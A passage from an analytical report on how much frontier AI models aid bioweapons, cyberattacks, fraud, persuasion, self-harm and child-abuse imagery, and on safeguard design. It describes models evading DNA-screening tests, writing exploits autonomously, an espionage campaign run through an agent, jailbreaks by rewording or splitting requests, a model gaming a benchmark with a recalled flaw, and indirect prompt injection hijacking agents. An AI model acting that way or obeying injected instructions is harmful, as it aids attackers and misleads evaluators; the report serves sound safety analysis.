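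Repeating the trial would be useful because its results are already out of date. One of its co-authors, writing for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, notes that four new frontier models appeared while the trial was running. The trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, whereas developers often have only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. The co-author proposes running such trials about every six months to check what the quicker benchmarks seem to show. Developers who wait for a trial to prove the danger will be late, because good classifiers take months to build and longer to refine. They therefore have good reason to prepare safeguards before the evidence is conclusive, at least where a mistake could kill many people.

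### Scientists using newer models

For the models of 2026, the best evidence comes from developers' own trials, which mostly involve trained scientists and end with a written plan. The system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a safety document Anthropic published with the model in April 2026, describes a trial with PhD-level biologists who had no weapons background. They had 16 hours over three days to write a complete protocol for recreating a virus by a published method. Graders checked for 18 critical failures, any one of which would ruin the procedure.

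| Group | People | Average critical failures |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (earlier trial, four days) | 10 | 5.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, safeguards removed | 12 | 4.3 |

The Mythos Preview group also did significantly better than six biologists who had only the internet. But nobody produced a complete protocol, and the best one had two critical failures. Opus 4.6 users did worse than users of its predecessor, which suggests that differences of one or two failures between groups this small are partly noise. Mythos Preview also wrote the protocol without a biologist in five runs, using software tools, and averaged 4.0 critical failures. The biologists therefore did not measurably improve on what the model could do alone on this task. Anthropic notes that even experts would find it difficult to carry out a perfect protocol.

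In the same round of testing, more than a dozen specialists in biology and weapons defence tried to develop catastrophic scenarios with the model. They rated its help from 0 to 4, where 2 meant it saved an expert meaningful time and 4 meant rare insight comparable to a world-leading expert's. The median rating was 2, and nobody gave a 4. Several thought the model helped most with subjects the user knew least about, though one cautioned that people may simply not notice errors outside their own field.

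A defensive exercise with Claude Mythos 5, released in June, produced a more worrying result. Anthropic paired six biologists with people skilled at using language models and asked each pair to protect a crop against an imaginary engineered disease. Two of the three pairs with a generalist biologist outscored all three pairs with a plant-disease specialist. The pairs finished in 16 hours, and graders estimated that the work would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI. Every pair had the model, so the exercise can't show how much it helped. It does suggest that a capable generalist with a model can match a specialist, at least in a paper exercise.

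When Anthropic repeated the exercise with the later Mythos 5.1, the specialists did slightly better, but graders couldn't reliably tell the two kinds of team apart. Testers found that users who knew how to challenge the model tended to catch its mistakes, while others carried them forward. The mistakes included quantities that were wrong by a factor of ten and doses that were guesses. Anthropic concluded that the model could not replace the few specialists that a novel weapon would require. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, an outside assessment, points out that this conclusion depends mostly on the model's poor judgement and ideas in human-run tests. A later model could lose these weaknesses, and a company judging its own product from a few small exercises might be slow to notice.

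### The thinner evidence on chemical weapons

The main controlled evidence on chemical weapons comes from Amazon, where Gupta and colleagues tested an unnamed model before its release. They collected attack plans from 527 participants with little relevant training, 137 in the chemical part. The imaginary chemical attacker worked alone, had $7,500 and wanted at least 100 casualties. Some participants wrote a plan with the model, some with only the internet, and some without the model before revising it with the model's help. Experts graded the plans without knowing which had involved the model.

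Gupta and colleagues counted uplift as material only if it was statistically significant and at least a tenth of the grading scale, for both new and revised plans. A model that helped only with revision therefore could not meet the standard. Only the radiological plans met it. In the chemical plans, the model gave no measurable technical uplift, but revising with it improved some practical parts, such as avoiding detection, by nearly enough to count.

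Graders rated the instruction in 69% of the model-assisted chemical plans as expert-level or better, but the plans as a whole did not show material uplift. An evaluator who looked only at the model's answers would have reached a much more alarming conclusion. Nobody carried out any of the plans, so their quality is a matter of expert opinion.

Trials with chemists point to more uplift, but they are very small. For Mythos 5, Anthropic compared seven PhD chemists who had the model with three who had only the internet, and reported significant uplift, mostly at a moderate level. The plans looked plausible but had physical and scaling problems that the model couldn't solve. It also made arithmetic mistakes and presented invented quantities as confidently as sourced ones. Separately, chemical weapons specialists rated its help at or near specialist level, higher than the biologists did. Two chemistry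 experts compared Mythos 5.1 to a knowledgeable colleague, and a third scored its help at zero.

None of these studies tested whether anyone could carry out the chemistry. A developer should therefore treat chemical uplift as uncertain and not take the null result in Amazon's trial as evidence of safety. A chemical attack could do less damage than a pandemic because chemical agents can't spread from person to person, but a single attack could still kill thousands.

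### Does expert uplift matter more?

Some critics of the Active Site trial argue that novices were the wrong people to test, because experts know what to ask and can spot a bad answer, and so will benefit from a better model long before novices do. By the time novices succeed in a trial, people with partial training may have had dangerous help for years. Two past attacks give the argument some support. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which attacked the Tokyo subway with sarin in 1995, had members with graduate training in science, and the FBI concluded that a US government biodefence researcher sent the anthrax letters of 2001.

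The usual reply is that there are far more novices. The comparison depends on both the number of potential attackers and the added chance that each one succeeds. The populations in the table below roughly match those of the United States. The other figures are invented, including the assumption that one person in a million in every group would try to cause a pandemic if they thought they could.

| Group | People | Would-be attackers | Added chance of success | Expected extra successes |
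|---|---|---|---|---|
| No biology training | 300 million | 300 | 0.01 percentage points | 0.03 |
| Biology degree | 3 million | 3 | 1 percentage point | 0.03 |
| Biology doctorate | 200,000 | 0.2 | 5 percentage points | 0.01 |

On these numbers, a tiny gain for novices matters more than a large gain for people with doctorates. No trial could measure the novices' gain, because if a model adds 0.01 percentage points to their chance of success, researchers would need about 10,000 novices in the model group to expect even one extra success. Finding no clear effect among 153 people therefore doesn't show whether novice uplift is dangerous. But the novices' share of the risk is also based on a guess that nobody can check, and that share would be zero if the model doesn't actually help them.

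People with some training deserve more attention than either side of this dispute usually gives them. They far outnumber specialists and are much better than novices at using a model's answers. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that people with basic university training in biology may gain more than novices, and that experts in neighbouring fields may use AI to work in an unfamiliar one. The defensive exercises with Mythos 5 and 5.1 fit that pattern. The critics are right that expert uplift is the better early warning, but that doesn't justify ignoring novices.

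*How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) describes a survey of more than 100 national security experts. Of those surveyed, 70% thought AI already meaningfully raises the risk of a biological weapon or will within two to three years. They named help for less-skilled actors and states as the main threat. Their views are some evidence of the risk, but specialists overestimated how much models would help in the one large laboratory trial.

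METR's author wants researchers to start piloting trials with expert teams, although such teams are harder to recruit and their success is harder to define. Until someone runs such a trial in a laboratory, claims about how much models help experts will rest on written plans and the experts' own impressions.

### What DNA-synthesis screening adds

A person who wants to build a virus from its genetic sequence will usually need to order synthetic DNA. Suppliers can compare each order with the sequences of dangerous organisms and check who the customer is. Good screening would stop novices and experts alike, whichever model they used, but not someone, such as a laboratory employee, who already has a dangerous organism. It also doesn't apply to most chemical weapons. The MIT study of 38 suppliers showed that many fill orders they ought to question.

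A model might help an attacker get round DNA suppliers' screening, so screening and AI safeguards can fail together. Anthropic tests for this by asking its models to design DNA that would pass the screening and still work. Mythos Preview could do one or the other but not reliably both. Mythos 5 managed both for 2 of 10 pathogens against at least one screening method, and Mythos 5.1 met every criterion for only one pathogen, once. The models already get full marks for passing the screening, and mostly lose marks on whether the design works. Anthropic doubts that the automated grading reflects real biology and plans to retire the test, so these scores are weak evidence of either danger or safety.

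In the invented pandemic case, screening that stopped nine in ten projects cut expected harm from $10 billion a year to $1 billion. If a jailbroken model helped half of the projects evade screening altogether, expected harm would rise to $5.5 billion a year. A developer that counts on screening to limit the damage from a jailbreak therefore has to protect advice on evading screening at least as strongly as help with the biology itself.

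### Where one bypass would matter

A single answer that should have been blocked would do little for someone with no training and no laboratory. In the Active Site trial, 73 of the 77 people with access to models failed to complete the core sequence, even though they used the models for eight weeks with no classifier blocking them. A real novice would need a universal jailbreak that kept working for weeks or months, which would give the developer a chance to notice. Safeguards have to withstand long campaigns by novices, but an isolated leak is tolerable unless it supplies the one thing they lack.

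A narrow jailbreak could be much more useful to someone with a science degree and access to a laboratory who is stuck on a particular problem. This person may need only a few answers, knows how to ask for them and has a better chance of recognising a wrong one. The same is true of a small team of scientists working outside their own specialities. Biological safeguards most need worst-case robustness against these attackers, even though no trial has yet shown that a model's help could be enough for them to produce a weapon.

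Anthropic concedes in its card for Mythos 5 that a well-resourced state could have a significant chance of obtaining the model's biological abilities without safeguards, for example by stealing the weights. Bettelheim and Owens report that Anthropic disrupted five possible cases of weapons-relevant biology between December and August, and took them as evidence that state actors routinely evade its access controls. A state also has its own experts, so a single jailbreak adds less to what it can already do.

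The most sensitive steps are those where the attacker lacks something a written answer can supply: combining methods from several fields, finding the fatal flaw in a plan, working out why an experiment failed, or getting an order past a supplier. Models are already good at some of these and improving at others. Growing cells and handling equipment depend more on practice, and most questions about them come from students. A developer can let its models answer those questions freely and keep its strictest classifiers for the few subjects where a correct answer would remove a trained person's last obstacle.

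## Measuring how much models help with cyberattacks

A model that can run commands can carry out part or all of a cyberattack itself, so the attacker may have much less left to do than someone who gets good advice on growing a virus but still has to grow it. Attackers can also try many targets at once for little money, and they often learn within seconds whether an attempt worked.

Other features of computer security help defenders. To break into a system, an attacker usually needs a vulnerability, which is a flaw in its software, and an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of the flaw. Defenders look for the same flaws to fix them. Once a software maker issues a patch, or correction, everyone who installs it is safe from that flaw, and patches can reach people faster than vaccines can.

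Hacking ability is also easier to measure than biological ability. Researchers can build a practice network, tell a model to break in and have a program check whether it succeeded. A common test is the capture-the-flag challenge, in which the model must exploit a weakness to retrieve a hidden "flag". As a result, there is far more evidence about what models can do alone than about how much they help people.

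### Trials with human attackers

Randomised trials with human attackers are scarce. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports the main one, which AISI commissioned from RAND and which ran from September 2025 to January 2026. The researchers recruited 157 people, gave half of them models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, and tested everyone on three simulated attacks. Almost nobody completed the harder attacks, with or without a model, and most differences between the groups were not statistically significant.

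On the easiest attack, models raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among people with technical skills. Novices gained most on the opening questions, so the models may have helped them more with getting started than with the attack as a whole. Half of the people with models ran into refusals, and 40% of those needed three or more follow-ups, which slowed them down.

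These results went out of date within months. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 running in Claude Code, a program that lets a model run commands on a computer. Claude Code solved each challenge in under an hour, while participants in the trial had eight hours to work on them. Solving all the challenges cost less than $20 in total. The prompts contained no meaningful security knowledge, and a person stepped in only when a process hung.

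The retest used newer models and also let them act on their own, so it can't show how much each change contributed. It involved no novices. Sperisen and colleagues infer that anyone who can install Claude Code now has these abilities, which is reasonable given how little the person had to do.

Smaller studies add only a little evidence. In *Script Kiddie Uplift*, 38 novices made 101 attempts at simple hacking tasks, and those with AI-written code got nearly one step further on average. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (Schachner and Wachter, 2026) followed a single student. A comparison of 1,078 teams in a hacking competition, described in IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026), found that AI helped experienced teams, while weaker teams did worse with it. This is the opposite of what RAND's trial tentatively suggested, but the competition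 teams were not assigned at random.

### What the models of 2026 can do

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and gave it only to selected organisations because of its hacking ability. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report that the model found and exploited zero-days (flaws unknown to a program's makers) in every major operating system and web browser. The oldest flaw it found had existed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

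Carlini and colleagues also compared Mythos Preview with Claude Opus 4.6 on flaws in the part of the Firefox browser that runs code from websites. Opus 4.6 produced working exploits twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced them 181 times. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview in the evening for a way to run their own code on someone else's machine, and had a complete exploit by the next morning.

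Outside tests support the company's account. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a simulated corporate network that an attacker can take over in 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview succeeded in three of ten attempts, and no earlier model had succeeded. Shah's (2026) *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* reports that a newer version, which AISI tested in May, succeeded in six of ten. The newer version also completed a second simulation, built around industrial equipment, in three of ten attempts.

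Three in ten is a high success rate for an attacker who can easily retry. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in ten is 97%. But AISI's networks had no defenders watching them, and the model wasn't penalized for setting off alarms. On a real network, one failed attempt might alert someone who could block the rest.

Models' cyber capabilities have also improved faster than AISI estimated. In November 2025 it estimated that they were doubling every eight months, and by February it had shortened that to 4.7 months. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded the faster trend.

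Some sceptics thought Anthropic was exaggerating, because GPT-5.5 seemed just as good as Mythos Preview. On AISI's expert-level challenges, GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% and Mythos Preview 68.6%, according to ProPakistani's *GPT 5.5 Reportedly Ahead of Anthropic’s Hyped Up Mythos in Cybersecurity Test* (2026). The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in June and found that the confusion arose because some comparisons used an early version of Mythos Preview and others used tests that had become so easy that they no longer separated the two models.

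Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen sets of tests, most of which measure exploit-writing. It estimates that Mythos Preview is about seven months ahead of the previous trend (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months) and GPT-5.5 about three months ahead.

The gain in finding flaws is less clear. Across 21 organisations, the number of serious vulnerabilities recorded in May was 262% above the 2025 baseline. But Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million in free use of Mythos Preview, so they may simply have searched much harder. The model found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, a heavily audited code library whose maintainers had already checked it with several AI tools. Epoch AI thinks the model's advantage in finding flaws is mostly that it raises fewer false alarms and better judges which flaws are serious.

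The case for robust safeguards is stronger for exploit-writing, because Mythos Preview was clearly better at it than anything attackers could get elsewhere. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that Anthropic worried most about the model's ability to turn flaws into complete attack chains.

### The evidence on Astra

OpenAI faced a similar decision with Astra, an upcoming model. On 7 August 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity under its safety policy. That level requires stronger safeguards even during development.

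A model is Critical if it can do either of two things:

- find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help
- devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal

OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, that Astra "may" meet the threshold. By 1 September, when it published *Path to Astra* (2026), it had concluded that Astra did.

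OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests in which experts supervised the model but gave it no ideas. Astra built a working attack on a widely used browser in 29 hours, but the experts then found that the test copy of the browser lacked some of the usual protections. Astra adapted the attack to the official release in another 12 hours. It also developed an exploit within 12 hours that raised an ordinary user's privileges on a hardened operating system.

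OpenAI suspects that training data inflated Astra's 100% score on ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits for known flaws. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given and instead used a different published flaw that it recalled from its training data.

The security company Irregular tested Astra on real software and hardware. Its report, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, says that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found zero-days in widely used systems. But neither model solved any of the hardest challenges, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI's experts did see attacks succeed on targets they called hardened, so they and Irregular may define the word differently. Astra was also barely better at evasion than GPT-5.6 Sol, succeeding 52% of the time compared with 51%. Defenders who monitor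 their systems may therefore still catch attacks that better models make easier to launch.

### How patches help attackers

A patch protects only the people who install it, and attackers can find the flaw it fixes by comparing the old and new versions of the program. This used to take specialists weeks. The WannaCry attack of 2017 came 59 days after Microsoft released a patch for the flaw it exploited.

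In *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) gave Mythos Preview 21 patches for the core of Windows, and it built eight complete exploits at about $2,000 each. It built another eight from 18 Firefox patches. The first Firefox exploit took just under an hour, while the corrected version of Firefox didn't reach users until 18 days after the fix became public. Windows Autopatch, one of the faster update services, typically takes seven days to offer a patch to 90% of an organisation's devices.

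With its safeguards off, the publicly available Claude Opus 4.8 built two of the Firefox exploits and none of the Windows ones, so access to the stronger model made a difference.

Speed matters because the number of exposed machines falls as people install the patch. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a million computers have a flaw and that half of those still exposed are patched each week. An attacker who has an exploit after 12 hours can reach about 950,000 of them, and one who needs 59 days can reach about 3,000. In practice, many machines stay exposed for months, as WannaCry showed. Still, a safeguard that delays an attacker by a few weeks can prevent much of the damage from a flaw that has a patch. Delay helps less against a zero-day, because nobody has started to fix it.

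### What attackers have done so far

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analyzes 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Two-thirds had used AI to develop malware. Only 6.5% had used it to move between computers inside a victim's network, and these accounts had the highest risk scores on average.

The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Anthropic chose accounts with enough detail to classify, designed the scoring system and had Claude do some of the grading. Better detection may also explain part of the rise. The figures are good evidence of what attackers try to do with Claude but weaker evidence of how fast the threat is growing.

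The most serious case was an espionage campaign that Anthropic disrupted in 2025. The attackers connected Claude Code to ordinary hacking tools and broke into government and infrastructure targets in several countries. Claude searched networks, collected login keys and chose many of its own next steps, while people set the goals and directed the final theft of data. The campaign used 30 recognised hacking techniques, fewer than some low-risk accounts used. Its danger came from the software the attackers had built to link the steps together. A classifier that judged each request separately could easily miss that software.

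### Four kinds of request

Anthropic divides cyber requests to Claude Fable 5, its general-release model, into four categories.

| Category | Examples | What the classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, spyware, sabotage of power or water systems, hiding from security software | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models can't find | Block until Anthropic has better ways to limit access to trustworthy users |
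| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models or tools can find | Allow many requests, but block a large share as a safety margin |
| Benign | Fixing known flaws, analysing malware, setting up firewalls | Allow |

Anthropic prohibits tasks that help attackers far more than defenders, even though defenders regularly use some of them. It blocks ransomware no matter how many other models would write it. Few honest users need ransomware, so blocking it does little harm.

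Anthropic considers which flaws attackers could find without Fable 5. It wants Fable 5 to find flaws that many available models can already find, so that somebody can fix them, but it wants to keep attackers from using Fable 5 to find flaws that no other model can.

Under this rule, the same task can become less sensitive over time. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a severe flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak would have been serious if it let a model find the flaw before any other tool could. Every scanner now detects Log4Shell, so the same jailbreak would score zero on Anthropic's draft severity scale.

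However, the rule is hard to apply. A request to look for flaws in a program reads the same whether the program contains a beginner's mistake or one that experts have missed for 27 years, and a classifier may not be able to tell which it is until the model has found the flaw. The rule also depends on competitors, because once one company lets everyone find subtle flaws, the others have less reason to block the same work.

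At Astra's launch, OpenAI similarly let general users get help with secure code review but not with creating exploits, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*.

### Matching robustness to the task

Some of the tasks a developer blocks need much stronger safeguards than others, and developing new exploits for widely used software needs the strongest. An exploit is code, so an attacker who has obtained one can copy it, sell it and use it on every exposed machine without going back to the model. A narrow jailbreak that works once may be enough. One of the catastrophes OpenAI plans for is a worm built on such an exploit. These safeguards have to hold against skilled attackers, who can immediately test whether the code works and try again if it doesn't.

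An attack inside a victim's network takes many steps, which gives the model's developer more time to notice it. Even so, the attackers in the espionage campaign broke into some targets before Anthropic stopped them. OpenAI's threat model includes attackers who split an operation into harmless-looking requests across several accounts and products. A developer therefore has to test whether its safeguards can recognise a whole campaign from such requests.

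Monitoring and refusals that work in most cases are enough for simple malicious scripts, which attackers can easily get elsewhere. Any blocking of work such as fixing known flaws does more harm than good.

### Who loses when developers block more

Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to gain more than attackers in the long run and, like Kapoor and Narayanan, point to how earlier flaw-finding tools helped defenders. They are less confident about the next few years. When they wrote in April, maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities that Mythos Preview had found. A model can find flaws much faster than people can check and repair them.

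Cost may also favour attackers. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2025), a Washington think tank, warns that defenders may become unable to afford the best models for all their systems. Attackers would need to pay only to attack one part of them.

Broad blocking hurts defenders without special access, while criminals can switch to a model with weaker safeguards. Anthropic's high-risk category includes much of the daily work of people hired to test companies' security. OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately wants, including for defensive work. Vetted-access programmes help those who get in, but a volunteer who maintains a small code library may never apply.

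If developers block too little, attackers can get the help they need by combining answers that models are allowed to give. *Script Kiddie Uplift* tested ten models and found that they rarely refused when users asked for one step at a time, even though the same models recognised the danger in a separate evaluation.

Letting models find flaws but not write exploits restricts the skill in which the strongest models are furthest ahead, but it also makes defenders' work harder. Epoch AI attributes Mythos Preview's low rate of false alarms partly to its skill at writing exploits, since a working exploit proves that a flaw is real. A maintainer who receives a hundred reports without such proof has to check every one. For software on millions of machines, that extra work is still justified, because the restriction keeps new exploits from attackers while the makers fix the worst flaws.

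A developer could reduce the burden by letting the model show that a flaw crashes a program, but stopping it before it takes control of the program. A crash is often enough to convince a maintainer that the flaw is real. It also helps attackers, and Xiao and colleagues count producing one among the hardest steps in building an exploit. In their Firefox tests, though, Opus 4.8 produced crashes from 11 of the 18 patches and working exploits from only two. An attacker who got a crash from a restricted model and took it to a model like Opus 4.8 would usually still not have gotten a working exploit.

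## Fraud, persuasion, self-harm and hijacked agents

Most harmful requests don't involve pathogens or exploits, and developers rely on ordinary refusals to handle many of them. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the company can offer Fable 5.2 to everyone because it has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology.

Anthropic says its cyber classifiers don't cover fraud and scams that involve no malware, cheating in games, automated purchasing, or theft from cryptocurrency wallets. It also doesn't try to stop people from extracting the system prompt (the standing instructions that a product gives its model), because it publishes its own. Other classifiers block some of the listed activities, and Anthropic considers some of them harmless, so the list doesn't mean that Fable will write a scam for anyone who asks. The cyber classifiers should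 block a phishing message that delivers malware, but not one that persuades the victim to make a bank transfer.

Ordinary refusal works much better on single requests than in long conversations. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 gives the share of acceptable responses with the production classifiers off. "App" means Anthropic's claude.ai, which adds a system prompt with safety instructions.

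| Area | Single requests, no system prompt | Long conversations, no system prompt | Long conversations, app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm | 99.3% | 60% | 94% |
| Child safety | 99.9% | 84% | 100% |
| Elections | 99.7% | 90% | 88% |

Each area has its own grading rules, so the rows don't show which subject the model handles best. Whether the weaker figures are good enough depends on the harm.

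### Fraud and scams

Americans reported nearly $21 billion in cybercrime losses in 2025, including $893 million from AI-enabled scams (Senate Aging Committee, 2026). The Consumer Federation of America estimates the true losses at $148.2 billion, with another $6.3 billion from AI-enabled fraud (beSpacific, *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes*, 2026). Both estimates are about seven times the reported figures, so the AI estimate is probably based on the same complaints, scaled up for under-reporting. Neither AI figure measures how much AI added to losses, because a scammer who cloned a voice might have succeeded with a plain phone call.

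The $893 million came from just over 22,000 complaints, or about $40,000 each. That is 80 times the $500 per theft in the invented phishing case, though victims are more likely to report large losses than small ones. At $40,000 per theft, blocking 99% of attempts would leave $40 million a year in expected harm. If scammers made 100 tries each and 63% of the scammers got through, the expected harm would be about $2.5 billion a year, which looks like a good reason for a robust safeguard.

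But the invented case also assumed that the model adds a full percentage point to a scammer's chance of success, which is probably far too high for scam messages. The Consumer Federation of America's *Scamplified* (2025) describes many generative AI tools on the market that already make scams faster and more convincing. Writing a message that asks for money doesn't require the best model available, so a scammer who meets a refusal can usually switch to another tool.

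Later defences also work better against fraud than against most harms in this field. Biometric Update's *Study finds AI fraud losses decline, but the risks are growing* covers an annual survey by the research firm Javelin, which found scam losses had fallen while fraud with newly opened accounts had surged. Banks and criminals were both adopting AI. These results are mixed, but banks can see the losses and adjust.

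Average-case refusal is therefore enough for scam text. Software that carries out the scam deserves more care, since it replaces the staff a criminal would otherwise have to hire. When Anthropic gave Fable 5.1 control of a computer and 112 harmful tasks covering surveillance, harmful content and abuse at scale, the model refused about 86% of them. But an operation that runs thousands of accounts is easier to spot than a single message, so a developer will usually gain more from monitoring than from trying to make every refusal unbreakable.

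### Political persuasion

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tests how far chatbots can move people's opinions. In its second experiment, run in November 2025, chatbots argued with 6,157 people about one of two political issues. The estimated effect was largest for Claude Sonnet 4.5, at 0.187 on the study's scale, and smallest for Grok 4, at 0.118. The standard errors were 0.051 and 0.030, so the gap between the two could easily be due to chance. The second experiment had no human persuaders because older models had already beaten them in the first.

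*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) is more cautious. It pooled seven studies with 17,422 participants and concluded that models can match human persuaders, but that their success depends strongly on the setting. A few factors accounted for 82% of the variation between studies, though this figure may overstate how much they explain because the analysis had only 12 estimates.

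These experiments measured what happens when a model complies with a request to argue for something, so they can't show whether refusals protect voters. There is good reason to doubt it, because arguing for a policy is ordinary political speech, and Anthropic considers it a fault when its models refuse to do it. A propagandist can openly ask for a persuasive essay and get one, which is the problem Narayanan and Kapoor raised about disinformation.

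It is clearer what a model should refuse when the deception is about who is speaking. In Anthropic's tests, Fable 5.1 helped with a campaign's legitimate messages but declined to write the posting schedule and fake account histories that would have made the campaign's accounts look independent. It also wrote a scene for a novel about a deceptive phone call on polling places, but left out the script of the call, which would have worked just as well on real voters. Its responses were less careful when a user kept rewording a request for a list of fake supporters. It kept refusing, but also explained how someone could construct such a list.

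Warnings are an alternative to refusal, but people who run deceptive campaigns won't attach them. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), telling people that a chatbot was biased against their party reduced its persuasive effect by 28%, and a milder warning reduced it by 23%. However, the chatbot in that experiment was correcting misconceptions, so the warnings made people more likely to keep believing something false.

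The case for average-case refusal would weaken if one person could use a model to run a whole influence campaign. Anthropic tests for this with a version of the model that has no refusal training. It places the model in simulated social networks with account bans and posting limits, and tells it to spend several weeks either inflaming social divisions or discouraging one candidate's supporters from voting. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5 was far from able to run such an operation alone. The unrestricted version of Fable 5.1 scored within the range for Anthropic's higher danger tier, which covers models that can run the operation from start to finish with less than 10% human oversight.

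Anthropic reasonably calls the Fable 5.1 result inconclusive, because the test appears to have become too easy and the targets were simulated people. We still don't know whether a model could shift a close election by itself. That harm would be harder to undo than fraud, since victims can sometimes get their money back but a country can rarely rerun an election. If trials with real people showed that a model could do this, developers would need much stronger safeguards against running fake accounts than against writing arguments.

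### Self-harm

In self-harm cases, the person in danger is usually the user, who is rarely trying to defeat a safeguard. Developers need the model to respond well throughout a long, ordinary conversation with someone who is struggling. Tests that use single questions can miss almost all the failures that occur in such conversations.

Anthropic's staff wrote descriptions of users and had another model play those users in conversations of many turns. Without a system prompt, Fable 5.1 responded appropriately throughout 60% of the conversations (±14 percentage points), but it had handled 99.3% of single requests safely. If each reply had an independent 0.7% chance of going wrong, it would take more than 70 replies for the chance of a conversation without failures to fall to 60%. The two tests are graded differently, so the comparison is rough, but long conversations probably reveal problems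 that single requests don't.

Most of the failures Anthropic describes are subtle. The model sometimes implied that self-harm works as a way of coping, or agreed too readily with a user's fears about seeking help, in replies that also discouraged self-harm and pointed to human support. A filter for dangerous facts would not catch these sympathetic sentences.

Before launch, Anthropic added wording to the claude.ai system prompt that steers the model away from calling self-harm effective, and the app scored 94%. Anthropic had dealt with setbacks in the previous model, Mythos 5, in much the same way. This fix applies only to the app. Another company can build a companion chatbot on the same model without those instructions, and that chatbot may score closer to the 60%.

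Stricter blocking could make matters worse, because a person who has just admitted to suicidal thoughts may take a blocked reply as a rejection. Some users will reword a question after a refusal, for example by presenting it as fiction. Tests should therefore cover persistent and distressed users, but they don't require expert jailbreakers. Average-case refusal is the right kind of standard for self-harm, as long as the average covers whole conversations in every product that uses the model.

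### Sexual images of children

AI-generated sexual images of children are a more serious risk than a count of deaths or dollars would suggest. Almost every other harm in this field requires further steps after the model answers, which gives defences such as banks, spam filters or vaccines a chance to prevent the damage. They can't do that here because the image itself is the harm. If it shows a real child, that child is a victim as soon as the image exists, and copies may circulate for the rest of the child's life.

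US and British law both prohibit realistic images of this kind even when they are computer-generated, and neither sets an acceptable failure rate. A hypothetical image service that receives 100,000 such requests a year and blocks 99.9% of them would still produce 100 illegal images. The existence of other tools weakens the case for strong safeguards against scam text, but it doesn't help the company that runs this service, because the company has still made the images.

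Strict safeguards do little to hinder honest users here, since nobody has a legitimate reason to request these images. A developer can check the finished picture as well as the request, and so can catch an image even when the prompt's wording hides its purpose. Developers of image and video generators should therefore aim for worst-case robustness against these requests. Testing the safeguards is awkward, because a tester who gets past them may commit a crime by generating the images.

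A text-only model such as Claude can't produce the images, but it could help someone build a system that does. Anthropic tests for this in multi-turn conversations, and reports that a small number of Fable 5.1's responses gave some technical help under limited conditions. Adding the production classifiers made such responses rarer. In other conversations, the model accepted a claim of protective purpose and described in detail how abusers groom children. Anthropic argues that this did not meaningfully help abusers, because child-protection literature contains the same detail. That argument works for information that parents and teachers need, but not for code that generates or distributes the images, which should get the same protection as the images themselves.

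### Agents that outsiders can hijack

An AI agent is a model that uses tools to act for its user, for example by reading email, browsing websites or editing code. In an indirect prompt injection, an outsider hides instructions in something the agent will read, and the agent follows them as if they came from the user. Training the model to refuse dangerous topics does little to stop these attacks, because the user has done nothing wrong and the hidden instruction may look as harmless as "forward this message".

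Anthropic points out that any web page, advertisement or embedded document can carry such instructions, and that a browser agent can then click, download or fill in forms. Criminals have started to try this. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Barracuda found phishing emails with hidden text meant for AI assistants. EchoLeak, an earlier flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, let an attacker extract data without the user doing anything.

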